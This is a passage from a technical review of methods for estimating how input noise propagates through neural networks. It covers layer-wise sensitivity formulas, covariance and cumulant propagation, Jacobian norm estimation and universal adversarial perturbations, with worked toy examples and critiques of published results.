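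Each layer's output deviations become the next layer's input deviations, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the logits. *Sensitivity of Spiking Neural Networks Due to Input Perturbation* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) states this rule most explicitly, for networks whose neurons communicate through timed pulses. It sets each layer's input perturbation equal to the previous layer's vector of sensitivities.

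### The toy network at noise level 0.1

With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel, the pre-activations y1 and y2 of the toy network each have variance (2² + 1²) × 0.01 = 0.05. Each therefore has a standard deviation of 0.224 and an expected absolute change of 0.178. At the image used throughout, y1 is 4.5 standard deviations above zero and y2 is 6.7 above, so ReLU passes on almost all of the noise and the calculation up to this point is practically exact.

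The last layer computes the margin, 2·ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), and here the answer depends on what the first layer hands over:

| Handed to the last layer | Standard deviation of the margin | Expected absolute change | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute changes, used as fixed deviations | not defined | 0.18 | not defined |
| Variances, with y1 and y2 treated as independent | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.159 |
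| Variances and covariance | 0.574 | 0.46 | 0.192 |

The 0.18 comes from applying the rule of Zhu and colleagues literally, which gives 2 × 0.178 − 0.178 = 0.178. An expected absolute change is never negative, so the rule treats y1 and y2 as if they always moved up together, and most of the effect cancels. Zeng and He do something similar when they multiply the hidden sensitivities by the output weights and add the result to the output neuron's bias. Zhu and colleagues' tests on whole networks would hardly reveal the problem, because all the weights in those networks lie between 0 and 1. If every input pulse shifts in the same direction, every hidden neuron does too, so the rule has no opposite signs to ignore.

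Treating y1 and y2 as independent works much better, but it still gives an expected change 13% too low. The reason is the pixel x2, which enters y1 with weight −1 and y2 with weight 2. Noise that brightens this pixel lowers y1 and raises y2, and both effects reduce the margin. The covariance of y1 and y2 is (−1) × 2 × 0.01 = −0.02, so the variance of the margin is

4 × 0.05 + 0.05 − 4 × (−0.02) = 0.33.

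Independence drops the last term and leaves 0.25.

If the last layer added y2 instead of subtracting it, the covariance term would change sign and the variance would be 0.17. The average of 0.33 and 0.17 is 0.25, the value that independence gives. The independence assumption is therefore correct on average over networks whose weights have random signs. Forouzesh and colleagues derive a network's sensitivity in this setting, using independent, zero-mean normal weights. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) also uses random weights to compare how perturbations spread through dense and convolutional layers. In a single trained network, the weights are fixed and the covariance terms need not cancel.

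In an ordinary CNN, neighbouring outputs share more of their input than in the toy example. Two neighbouring outputs of a 3 × 3 filter share six of their nine pixels. After a second such layer, each output depends on a 5 × 5 patch and shares 20 of its 25 pixels with its neighbour.

The error also grows towards the tail of the distribution, so an algorithm that estimates the average change quite well can still be useless for predicting rare errors. At σ = 0.02, the estimated expected change is still 13% too low, but the predicted failure rate is 0.0000003, while the true rate is about 0.000007, more than twenty times as high.

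### Agreement with simulation

Xiang and colleagues checked their algorithm on MNIST with a basic CNN and all four kinds of noise described earlier. They report that the calculated sensitivity agrees with the actual output variation for individual feature maps (each the grid of outputs from a single filter), layers and entire networks. Salt-and-pepper noise is far from normally distributed and Rayleigh noise shifts the mean, so including them makes the test more demanding than using Gaussian noise alone.

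"Agreement" can mean rather little in this literature, however. Zeng and He trained small perceptrons on standard data sets, drew 10,000 random weight perturbations for each, and compared the simulated sensitivity with their formula. These are the results for networks with different numbers of hidden neurons:

| Data set and hidden neurons | Simulated | Calculated | Calculated ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
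| Iris, 4 | 0.174 | 0.403 | 2.3 |
| Iris, 5 | 0.0021 | 0.0077 | 3.6 |
| Iris, 7 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 2.0 |
| Wine, 4 | 0.281 | 0.629 | 2.2 |
| Wine, 5 | 0.516 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| Wine, 7 | 0.183 | 0.225 | 1.2 |

They conclude that the calculated values follow the same trend as the simulated ones and can serve as a relative scale. The formula ranks the three networks correctly on the iris data, but on the wine data it ranks the network that is most sensitive in simulation as the least sensitive. The 0.059 may be a misprint for 0.59, which would fit the other ratios better, but even then the formula ranks the networks with four and five hidden neurons in the wrong order.

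Zeng and He attribute the discrepancies to the polynomial approximation and expect higher degrees to reduce them, but the approximation is probably not the only cause. Their derivation also moves the absolute value outside the expectation, which is correct only if a given weight error changes the neuron's output in the same direction for every input. A higher-degree polynomial would not fix this, or the loss of signs between layers.

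Zhu and colleagues compared their formula with a simulation of a million random inputs on a network with 20 inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. The two agreed reasonably well, and both rose as the perturbation grew. The simulation took about 127 minutes on average, but this is a weak argument for the formula because a million samples is a very strict standard. If the time is proportional to the number of samples, a thousand would have taken about eight seconds. For the toy network, a thousand samples give the expected change to within about 0.021, while assuming independence gives an error of 0.059.

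Formulas have the advantage of giving a value for every neuron in the same pass. According to Zhu and colleagues, Zeng and Yeung used such values together with the output weights to decide which hidden neurons to remove from a perceptron, and the smaller networks generalised better.

### Why depth matters

A basic CNN for MNIST has few layers in which the independence error can build up. It is easy to calculate how fast the error can grow in a one-dimensional network that applies the filter (½, ½) repeatedly, with all ReLU units active and independent noise of standard deviation 1 on the pixels.

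| Number of layers | True standard deviation | Assuming independence at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

After two layers the estimate is 18% too low, an error that readers could easily miss on a graph. After eight layers it is too low by a factor of seven. Each layer averages neighbouring values that already share most of their noise, so averaging removes less noise than the formula assumes.

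A real network mixes many filters, so assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low. If a difference filter (½, −½) follows a single averaging filter, the true standard deviation is 0.35, but assuming independence gives 0.50. Some of these errors will cancel in a large network, but not necessarily all of them. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output in many deep CNNs, create another dependence. If both branches carry the same deviation, their sum has twice its standard deviation, but assuming independence gives only 1.41 times.

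*Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) covers noise that arises inside a network, as in optical hardware. It shows that the mean of the next layer's weights determines how correlated additive noise spreads, while the mean of their squares determines how uncorrelated noise accumulates. For example, if a hundred units each feed the next neuron with weight 0.1, independent deviations of standard deviation s in those units give the neuron's input a standard deviation of s, but identical deviations give it 10s. If half the weights are −0.1 instead, the independent deviations still produce s and the identical ones cancel.

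The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that the approximation works for similar networks and images, but weak evidence that it works for a network with fifty layers. Comparing the calculated and simulated deviations after every layer of the deeper network would test this directly. If their ratio drifts steadily away from 1, the agreement on a shallow network does not carry over. Methods that keep the covariance between units remove this particular error but require more computation.

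### Selecting a robust network

Xiang and colleagues propose using the measure to choose between networks. An error that multiplied every network's sensitivity by the same factor would not change the ranking, but the error from assuming independence depends on the weights, so it differs between networks.

A second toy network shows the consequence. It uses the same filter, (2, −1), but its logit for the correct class is 2·ReLU(y1) + 1.2·ReLU(y2), and its logit for the other class is always 3.3. Its margin at the usual image is 2 + 1.8 − 3.3 = 0.5, the same as the first network's, so a difference in margin cannot explain the result.

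| At noise level 0.1 | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change, assuming independence | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| True expected change | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Failure rate, assuming independence | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| True failure rate | 0.192 | 0.117 |

An engineer who assumes independence would choose the original network, which actually fails 64% more often. In the second network, noise in the shared pixel moves y1 and y2 in opposite directions, and the last layer adds them, which cancels much of the noise.

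Low sensitivity is not always good, so even an exact value of the expected change, divided by the margin, would not settle the choice. Zhu and colleagues argue that a network with very low sensitivity can generalise poorly, because it may treat a new input as a slightly altered copy of one it has learned. In the large experiments on Jacobian norms, however, trained image classifiers with lower sensitivity tended to generalise better. Both can be true, since a network that gives the same answer to every image has zero sensitivity but cannot distinguish between classes.

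## Tracking the mean and covariance of noise through the network

Much of the error in the layer-by-layer calculation comes from treating units as independent. Moment propagation removes this source of error by carrying a full covariance matrix, along with the mean, from layer to layer. It computes the mean and covariance of the logits in a single pass, without sampling.

Part of the method dates from 1999, when Frey and Hinton published the mean and variance of a ReLU unit under Gaussian noise. The covariance between two ReLU units was harder to derive, and for years researchers either approximated it or set it to zero. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series for it that works for any means and variances.

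### The algorithm

The pass starts from the mean and covariance of the noisy image. If the noise is independent across pixels, with mean zero and variance σ², the mean is the clean image and the covariance is σ² times the identity matrix. The pass then handles each layer in two steps.

The linear step turns a mean m and a covariance S into

mean = Wm + b
covariance = W S Wᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This is exact whatever the shape of the noise, and it covers convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling.

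The ReLU step needs an assumption, which is that the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. For a unit whose pre-activation has mean m and standard deviation s,

mean of the output = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)
variance of the output = (m² + s²)·Φ(m/s) + m·s·φ(m/s) − (mean of the output)²

with φ and Φ as before. A unit far above zero keeps its mean and variance, and a unit far below zero ends up with neither. At m = 0 the output has mean 0.40s and variance 0.34s², so noise that averages zero at the input still raises the unit's average output.

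The covariance between the outputs of units i and j is an infinite series:

Cov(i, j) = ρ·D1(i)·D1(j) + (ρ²/2!)·D2(i)·D2(j) + (ρ³/3!)·D3(i)·D3(j) + …

Here ρ is the correlation between the two pre-activations, and Dk is s^k times the k-th derivative of the unit's mean output with respect to m. For ReLU, writing a for m/s, the first four are

D1 = s·Φ(a)
D2 = s·φ(a)
D3 = −s·a·φ(a)
D4 = s·(a² − 1)·φ(a)

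Φ(a) is the probability that a unit is active, so the first term is the covariance of the two pre-activations multiplied by both units' probabilities of being active. The later terms correct for how the units switch on and off together.

In practice the series must be truncated. Wright and colleagues compared it with numerical integration for two units with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, over means from −5 to 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. The series converges more slowly when the correlation is stronger, and most slowly for a unit paired with itself, where ρ = 1. At m = 0, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25s² instead of 0.34s². The closed formula for the variance avoids this truncation error.

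### The toy network again

At noise level 0.1, both units of the toy network are almost always active, so the ReLU step changes practically nothing. The product W S Wᵀ includes the covariance between y1 and y2, so the pass computes the margin's exact variance, 0.33, which is 33 times the noise variance.

The ReLU formulas only matter when the noise is stronger. At noise level 0.5, each pre-activation has a standard deviation of 1.118, so y1 falls below zero 19% of the time and y2 9% of the time. The outputs of the two ReLUs have means of 1.113 and 1.547 and variances of 0.892 and 1.066. The first term of the series gives a covariance of −0.371 between them, and further terms bring it to −0.367. The margin has a mean of 0.68, up from 0.5 without noise, and a variance of 6.10. Ignoring the ReLUs would give a variance of 33 × 0.25 = 8.25.

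These figures are exact because the noise is Gaussian and the network has only one ReLU layer. They still do not determine the failure rate. The table shows what happens when an analyst fits a normal curve to each mean and standard deviation and reads off the probability of a margin at or below zero:

| Toy margin at noise level 0.5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUs ignored | 0.50 | 2.87 | 0.431 |
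| ReLU means and variances, no covariance | 0.68 | 2.15 | 0.376 |
| ReLU means, variances and covariance | 0.68 | 2.47 | 0.391 |
| True values | 0.68 | 2.47 | 0.432 |

The crudest calculation, which leaves out the ReLUs, comes closest to the true failure rate. In this network the ReLUs change the size of the margin far more often than its sign, so omitting them hardly affects the count of failures. This is specific to the example and doesn't justify omitting them elsewhere. The third row shows a more general problem. The ReLUs cut off part of the margin's lower tail and make the distribution lopsided, so a normal curve with the correct mean and variance gives the wrong probability that the margin is below zero.

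### When the Gaussian assumption holds

The same lopsidedness arises inside a deeper network. If the pixel noise is Gaussian, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, but each ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which creates a spike there. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its sums are closer to Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

How close the sum comes to a Gaussian depends on how many independent terms it contains. Skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, is zero for a Gaussian and 1.64 for the output of a ReLU whose pre-activation is centred on zero. For the average of 256 such independent outputs, it drops to 0.10. Units in a CNN share pixels, so a sum of 256 of them contains fewer than 256 independent contributions, and the skewness falls more slowly. Wright and colleagues offer the central limit theorem only as a loose justification and leave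 a theory of when the approximation applies to future work.

To test the calculation, they trained a CNN with three ReLU layers, two of them convolutional, on MNIST and added Gaussian noise with a randomly generated covariance to test images. They then compared the calculated moments with those of 75,000 simulated samples, and repeated this 200 times. For each of the ten logits, the average ratio of simulated to calculated variance was between 1.001 and 1.009. The means agreed to within 0.1%. On untrained convolutional networks with four and eight layers, the variances also agreed to within 1% on average.

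An error of 1% is far lower than any the perceptron formulas achieved. But the trained network was shallow, and the eight-layer networks had random weights. Training would change those weights and, as Wright and colleagues say, may create correlations between them.

### An earlier method and its factor of two

The same experiments included an older technique for comparison. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derived the output moments of a network with one linear layer, one layer of ReLUs and a second linear layer in their 2018 paper *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*. To apply the result to a deeper network, they keep one ReLU layer. They replace everything before it with a linear approximation around the input image, and everything after it with a linear approximation around the values this image produces there. They call this two-stage linearisation.

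Bibi and colleagues' formula for the mean holds for any Gaussian input. Their variance formula assumes that the input has mean zero and that the first linear layer has no bias, so every pre-activation is centred on zero. A noisy image does not satisfy this. Shifting the input's mean changes which ReLUs are active, and therefore the variance of the output. Bibi and colleagues argue that the restriction may matter little because shifting a random variable does not alter its variance, but this is true of the input, not the output.

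They tested both formulas on LeNet, a small CNN with max pooling, using noisy MNIST digits. For seven of the ten logits, the simulated mean was within 10% of the calculated one. For two others the ratio was only 0.58 and 0.70. The variances were off by roughly a factor of two, and the direction of the error differs between the two papers:

| Method and network | Simulated ÷ calculated variance, range over ten logits |
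|---|---|
| Bibi and colleagues' formula, on LeNet | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Bibi and colleagues' formula, on Wright and colleagues' CNN | 1.38 to 1.73 |
| Wright and colleagues' formula, on their CNN | 1.00 to 1.01 |

The older formula gave too high a variance in the first test and too low a variance in the second. Its zero-mean assumption can produce either error. It assigns every ReLU output a variance of 0.34s², but the true variance is s² for a unit far above zero and 0 for a unit far below. The estimate therefore tends to be too low when most units are active and too high when most are inactive. In the toy network at noise level 0.1, both units are active, and the formula gives the margin a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.33. The opposite errors in the two tests may be due to the CNNs having different shares of active units, although the CNNs also differed in pooling and noise.

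Bibi and colleagues suggest that knowing the variance up to a constant factor is enough for many purposes, such as designing noise that maximises it. But the factor varied even within their own paper. In a second test on LeNet, the ratios fell to between 0.21 and 0.38, so halving the formula's answer would not correct it.

Their best-known network was AlexNet, a larger CNN for photographs. They added the same perturbation to every image, designed to make the network misclassify many of them, plus faint Gaussian noise. The mean formula predicted that 38.62% of images would change class, and without the noise 38.70% did. This is a weak test of the formula because the noise was so faint that the mean logits were bound to be close to the logits without it.

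### Max pooling and skip connections

Wright and colleagues' formulas apply only when every nonlinear function acts on one unit at a time. Max pooling takes the maximum over several units, so they replaced the pooling layers with strided convolutions, which shrink the data by moving the filter more than one pixel at a time. This is reasonable when designing a new network, but it doesn't help with measuring an existing one that uses max pooling.

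There is another way, which they also mention. Max pooling breaks down into linear steps and ReLUs, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Applying this twice gives the maximum of four entries. The difficulty is that b appears both inside and outside the ReLU, so the calculation needs the covariance between a ReLU's output and a value that bypasses it. A skip connection creates the same need. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, supply the missing piece. For a pre-activation y with mean m and standard deviation s, and any value u that is jointly Gaussian with it,

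Cov(ReLU(y), u) = Cov(y, u)·Φ(m/s).

For four tied entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the first round of pairwise maxima has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682. The second round adds 0.466 to the mean, bringing it to 1.030. The exact mean is 1.029, so the method recovers the upward shift that a calculation based on variances alone misses.

It also gives the correct variance for the skip connection from the previous section. If a layer outputs u + ReLU(u), with u far above zero, the two branches each have variance s² and their covariance is also s², so the output variance is s² + s² + 2s² = 4s².

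Many deep CNNs have skip connections that jump over several layers. Kuang and Lin handle these by copying the values they carry into every layer in between, so that the covariance matrix also includes their covariances with the other units. This enlarges the matrix, which has four times as many entries if there are as many copied values as units in the layer.

### The size of the covariance matrix

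The covariance matrix of a layer with n units has n² entries. The first layer of Wright and colleagues' MNIST network has 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 units, so its matrix has about 630 million entries and takes 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing the full matrix becomes impractical for networks that process photographs. A layer with 64 feature maps of 224 × 224 has 3.2 million units, and its covariance matrix would take about 41 terabytes.

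If the pixel noise is independent, most of these entries are zero at first. Two outputs of a 3 × 3 filter share a pixel only if they are at most two positions apart in each direction. Each unit in a first layer with 32 feature maps is therefore correlated with at most 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 units, counting itself, which cuts the storage for the MNIST-sized layer to about 80 megabytes. ReLUs preserve these zeros, because functions of separate, independent pixels are independent. But a second 3 × 3 layer widens the neighbourhood to 9 × 9 positions, and after enough layers every unit is correlated with every other. If the noise is correlated across the whole image, as with a random change in brightness, there is no saving.

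Computing time grows even faster. Kuang and Lin note that the number of operations needed to compute W S Wᵀ grows with the cube of the layer's width, while the number needed to run a fully connected network on one input grows with the square. They timed their method against a simulation with 65,536 samples. With five hidden layers of 400 units, their method took 88 milliseconds and the simulation took 1.79 seconds. With twenty hidden layers of 100 units, their method took 24 milliseconds and the simulation took 878.

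As with the perceptron timings, the meaning of these timings depends on the number of samples. If simulation time is proportional to the number of samples, 88 milliseconds is enough for about 3,200 samples on the first network, and 24 milliseconds is enough for about 1,800 on the second. Either number is enough to estimate the average output to within a few per cent of the output's standard deviation. The standard error of that estimate depends on the variance of the output and the number of samples, not on the number of pixels in the image, so Kuang and Lin's statement that the computation needed for Monte Carlo grows exponentially with the number of inputs is not true for estimating an average.

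### Exact for one layer, approximate for many

Kuang and Lin's main result replaces the infinite series with closed formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions. The formulas express the covariance through the bivariate normal distribution function, which software can evaluate accurately, so there is no truncation error. For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, the mean and covariance are exact. In a deeper network, the only approximation is treating each layer's output as Gaussian.

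They tested the method on 36 random networks, some of them briefly trained on ten data points, at three levels of input variance. All the networks had three inputs and one output. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the calculated normal distribution and one with the simulated mean and variance. There were three main rivals:

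- Linearisation replaces the whole network with its tangent at the mean input.
- The 1995 unscented transform runs the network on 2n + 1 chosen inputs, where n is the number of input values, and computes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs.
- The 2002 unscented transform does the same, but its usual settings place the chosen inputs much closer to the mean.

When each input had a standard deviation of 10, the largest tested, the median ratio of the rival method's KL divergence to that of moment matching was about 340 for linearisation, 33 for the 1995 transform and 2,000 for the 2002 transform. The underlying errors differ by less, because for small errors the KL divergence grows with the square of the relative error in the standard deviation. On that basis, moment matching's errors were about 18, 6 and 45 times smaller, respectively. A standard deviation of 10 is an extreme setting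 that favours methods built for strong noise, but at 0.1 moment matching still beat linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

A theorem explains why moment matching is more accurate than linearisation at low noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation reduces the error of moment matching by a factor of about 16, but that of linearisation by a factor of only about 4, because linearisation misses the shift in the mean. The proof requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

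Kuang and Lin also construct a network that defeats each method, their own included:

- For linearisation, the network computes sin(x), and x has mean zero and a large variance. The linear estimate of the output variance equals the input variance and grows without limit, while the true value never exceeds 1/2.
- The unscented transform fails on a sine wave whose zeros fall exactly on the chosen inputs. Every run returns zero, and the method concludes that the output never varies.
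- Treating units as independent fails when m hidden units all copy the same input and the output averages them. The estimated variance is 1/m of the true one.
- Moment matching fails on a network with two steps. The hidden unit is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. The output is a large weight if the hidden unit exceeds 3, and zero otherwise.

In the last network the output is always zero, but the method uses a normal curve with mean 1 and variance 1, which gives a probability of 0.023 that the output exceeds 3. Raising the weight makes the error arbitrarily large. The example is artificial, but the mistake would matter in a safety estimate, which often concerns the probability of crossing a distant threshold.

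The formulas do not cover softmax, so they also exclude the attention layers of transformer models. This is a mild restriction for a CNN classifier, because the calculation can stop at the logits. The difference between two logits is linear in them, so its mean and variance follow directly from the logits' mean and covariance. A more serious limitation is that Kuang and Lin did not test the method on large problems. Results from a network with three inputs are weak evidence of how the method would perform on one with 150,528.

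### Beyond covariance

As the last counterexample shows, two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) extends moment propagation to capture more of this difference in wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

They use cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single variable, the third cumulant is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures asymmetry, and the fourth is the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The hidden unit in Kuang and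 Lin's counterexample has a third cumulant of 0 and a fourth of −2, so tracking the first four cumulants captures information about the shape of its distribution that the covariance does not.

Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network, layer by layer, much as before. At a linear layer, the third-order cumulants form a three-dimensional array, which the algorithm multiplies by the weight matrix along each dimension, just as W S Wᵀ multiplies S along both of its dimensions. At a nonlinear layer, the algorithm replaces the activation function with a truncated expansion in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables. Wright and colleagues' series is the special case that ignores all cumulants above the second order.

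A drawback is the size of the arrays. At width 256, the covariance matrix has 65,536 entries, the third-order array 16.8 million and the fourth-order array 4.3 billion. From the third order up, factorising the highest-order array saves a factor equal to the width without changing the result.

For networks with a large width n and a fixed number of layers, the factorised algorithm needs less computing time than Monte Carlo to reach a given mean squared error, by a factor proportional to n. Wu and colleagues proved this on average over random weights, for polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small target errors. They expect the proof to extend to ReLU, which is not a polynomial. They also conjecture that the error grows with depth roughly as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so a deep network must also be wide to keep the error small.

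The experiments at width 256 fit this picture. They used ReLU networks and counted arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Factorised algorithm compared with Monte Carlo |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

The count leaves out some redundant operations that a better program would avoid. In the existing program, steps that make up a small share of the arithmetic take most of the running time. Running it today would give a smaller advantage than the table suggests.

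Wu and colleagues also found that exact covariances between different units, Kuang and Lin's main contribution, would hardly matter in this setting. In a wide random network with n inputs and n hidden units, two different units have a typical correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, and the later terms of the series are tiny. Kuang and Lin's networks feed three inputs into hundreds of units, so many correlations stay high. CNNs are closer to Kuang and Lin's networks. Under independent pixel noise, neighbouring outputs of a 3 × 3 averaging filter have a correlation of 2/3, so accurate covariances should matter more in CNNs.

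### Rare events and the reason for the work

The largest gains were for improbable outcomes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the expected output is a probability. They compared their algorithm, with K = 3 and four hidden layers, to Monte Carlo with 5,695 samples, which takes about the same amount of arithmetic.

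Below a probability of 1 in 5,695, plain Monte Carlo sampling did worse than always guessing zero, because most runs contain no event and a run that happens to contain one gives an estimate that is far too high. The cumulant algorithm had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 in a million. It did better than all the alternatives in the test until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Sampling methods made for such rare events, described in a later section, are stronger competitors than plain Monte Carlo.

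Rare events are the main motive for the research. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses how to estimate how often an AI system behaves catastrophically, given a detector that recognises such behaviour. Random sampling is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare. Ordinary training also relies on samples, so it may never encounter the dangerous case. Wu and colleagues hope that training on a calculated estimate instead could make catastrophes much less likely, including in new conditions where the dangerous case becomes more common.

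The results so far are a long way from that. The networks are fully connected, with random weights and, in the main experiments, no biases. The input is Gaussian noise with no underlying image, and the main quantity is the average output, which by itself does not measure sensitivity. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees apply to random networks, not partly trained ones.

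The error analysis does not account for the structure that training gives the weights. Wu and colleagues propose splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. They cite one earlier step in that direction by Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used a version that stops at the covariance to train small models on MNIST, starting from separate statistics for each digit class.

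The center has since turned the problem into a public contest. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models", so the contest starts with random networks. According to AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, entrants receive a network's weights and must predict each neuron's average activation more accurately than a comparable amount of sampling would. The networks are 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In one entrant's tests at that depth, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling, which Wu and colleagues had begun to see at eight layers.

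## Estimating the response to small changes from gradients

Moment propagation stores a covariance matrix for every layer, which is impractical for networks that process photographs. Gradients require much less memory and computation. One backward pass, the routine that training software uses to compute derivatives, gives the derivative of the margin with respect to every pixel and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. But these derivatives describe the network only at one image and only for small changes.

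### Two norms of the Jacobian

For a small perturbation δ, the logits change by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at the image. Suppose the entries of δ are independent, with mean zero and variance s². Each logit's squared change is (J_k1·δ1 + J_k2·δ2 + …)². When this is multiplied out, the products of two different entries of δ average to zero and each squared entry averages to s². Adding up over the logits gives

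E‖Jδ‖² = s² × (sum of all squared entries of J) = s²·‖J‖F²

where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of that sum. The derivation holds for uniform noise as well as Gaussian noise.

The largest output change per unit of L2 input change is the spectral norm ‖J‖₂, which equals the largest singular value of J. The singular values are the factors by which J stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to ‖J‖F².

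In the toy network at the usual image, the rows of J are (4, −2, 0) for the correct class and (0, 2, −1) for the other. The squared entries add up to 25, so the Frobenius norm is 5. The singular values are √21 ≈ 4.58 and 2.

The margin's Jacobian has a single row, the gradient (4, −4, 1), so both of its norms are √33 ≈ 5.745. At noise level 0.1, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.574 and, for Gaussian noise, an average absolute change of 0.458. Both match the exact values found earlier.

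The formula fails if the noise is not independent across pixels. If the same random amount b brightens all three pixels, the margin changes by (4 − 4 + 1)·b = b, so brightness noise with standard deviation 0.1 changes the margin with a standard deviation of only 0.1. For noise with covariance matrix S, the expected squared change is the sum of the diagonal entries of J S Jᵀ. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that common corruptions often push images along directions that predicted the label in the training data, and that the network stays sensitive to changes in those directions. A norm that weights all directions equally can fail to reflect this sensitivity.

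### Computing the norms without forming the Jacobian

Building the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for a network trained on ImageNet. Two other operations take less computation because they don't build the full matrix. A vector-Jacobian product, uᵀJ, is the gradient of a weighted sum of the logits and takes one backward pass. A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, is the rate at which all the logits change as the image moves in direction v.

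Random projections can be used to estimate the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J. If u is a random unit vector in the space of the C logits, the average of C·‖uᵀJ‖² over many draws of u approaches ‖J‖F². *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida) proves this and derives the variance. One formula in the paper omits the factor C, which would make the squared norm 1,000 times too small for a 1,000-class network, but the proof and algorithm include it.

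In the toy network, a single projection gives a value between 8 and 42, with mean 25 and standard deviation 12. Averaging 100 projections reduces the standard deviation to 1.2. For any network, the standard deviation of one projection is less than 1.42 times the true value, and far lower if the sensitivity is spread over many directions. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, measured this spread as ‖J‖F²/‖J‖₂², which was about 32 for a CNN trained on the image set CIFAR-100. At that value, the relative standard deviation of one projection is at most about 20%, according to Hoffman and colleagues' variance formula.

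An analyst can also draw the random vectors in pixel space and use Jacobian-vector products. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prefer drawing them in output space during training because this reuses a forward pass already computed for training.

Power iteration computes the spectral norm:

1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
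2. Compute u = Jv. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Compute Jᵀu, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Starting from v = (1, 0, 0), successive estimates for the toy network are 4, 4.561 and 4.582, and the true value is 4.583. Each round shrinks the component along the second singular direction by a factor of 21/4 relative to the component along the first. The estimate can never exceed the true value, as in any search for a maximum.

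With other norms, power iteration can stop at a wrong answer. Tsyganov and colleagues show this for the norm that equals a matrix's largest row length, using a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correct answer is 2, but a standard adaptation of power iteration returns 1 for at least 29.5% of random starts, however long it runs. Their method estimates every row's length from random projections, picks the row with the largest estimate and computes that row's length exactly.

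Each of these norms applies only to the image at which it is computed. The next section covers bounds that hold over a region, including those from power iteration on layer weights.

### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single faint perturbation can make a network misclassify most natural images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations with a generalised power iteration. They looked for the one that changes a hidden layer's output most, assuming that a large change there will also change the predicted class.

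To cover many images at once, they stack the hidden-layer Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix J. For one layer of the CNN VGG-19, this matrix would take about 30 terabytes, so they compute only its products with vectors. They limit the perturbation by its L-infinity norm and measure the layer's response by the q-norm, (Σ|ai|^q)^(1/q), with q = 10, which gives most weight to the largest entries. Each round replaces v with

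sign(Jᵀψ(Jv)), where ψ(a) = sign(a)·|a|^(q−1) for each entry.

Taking the sign makes every pixel change by the full amount allowed. About 60 rounds were enough. The result was scaled to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale and added to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The best perturbation changed the predicted class of 60% of images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. With only 16 images in the stack, the VGG-19 figure was still 56%.

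They also asked whether the singular value, the size of the layer's response, could serve as a measure of robustness. These are their results for four layers in two networks, where the fooling rate is the share of images that changed class:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 0.52 | 785 | 0.60 |
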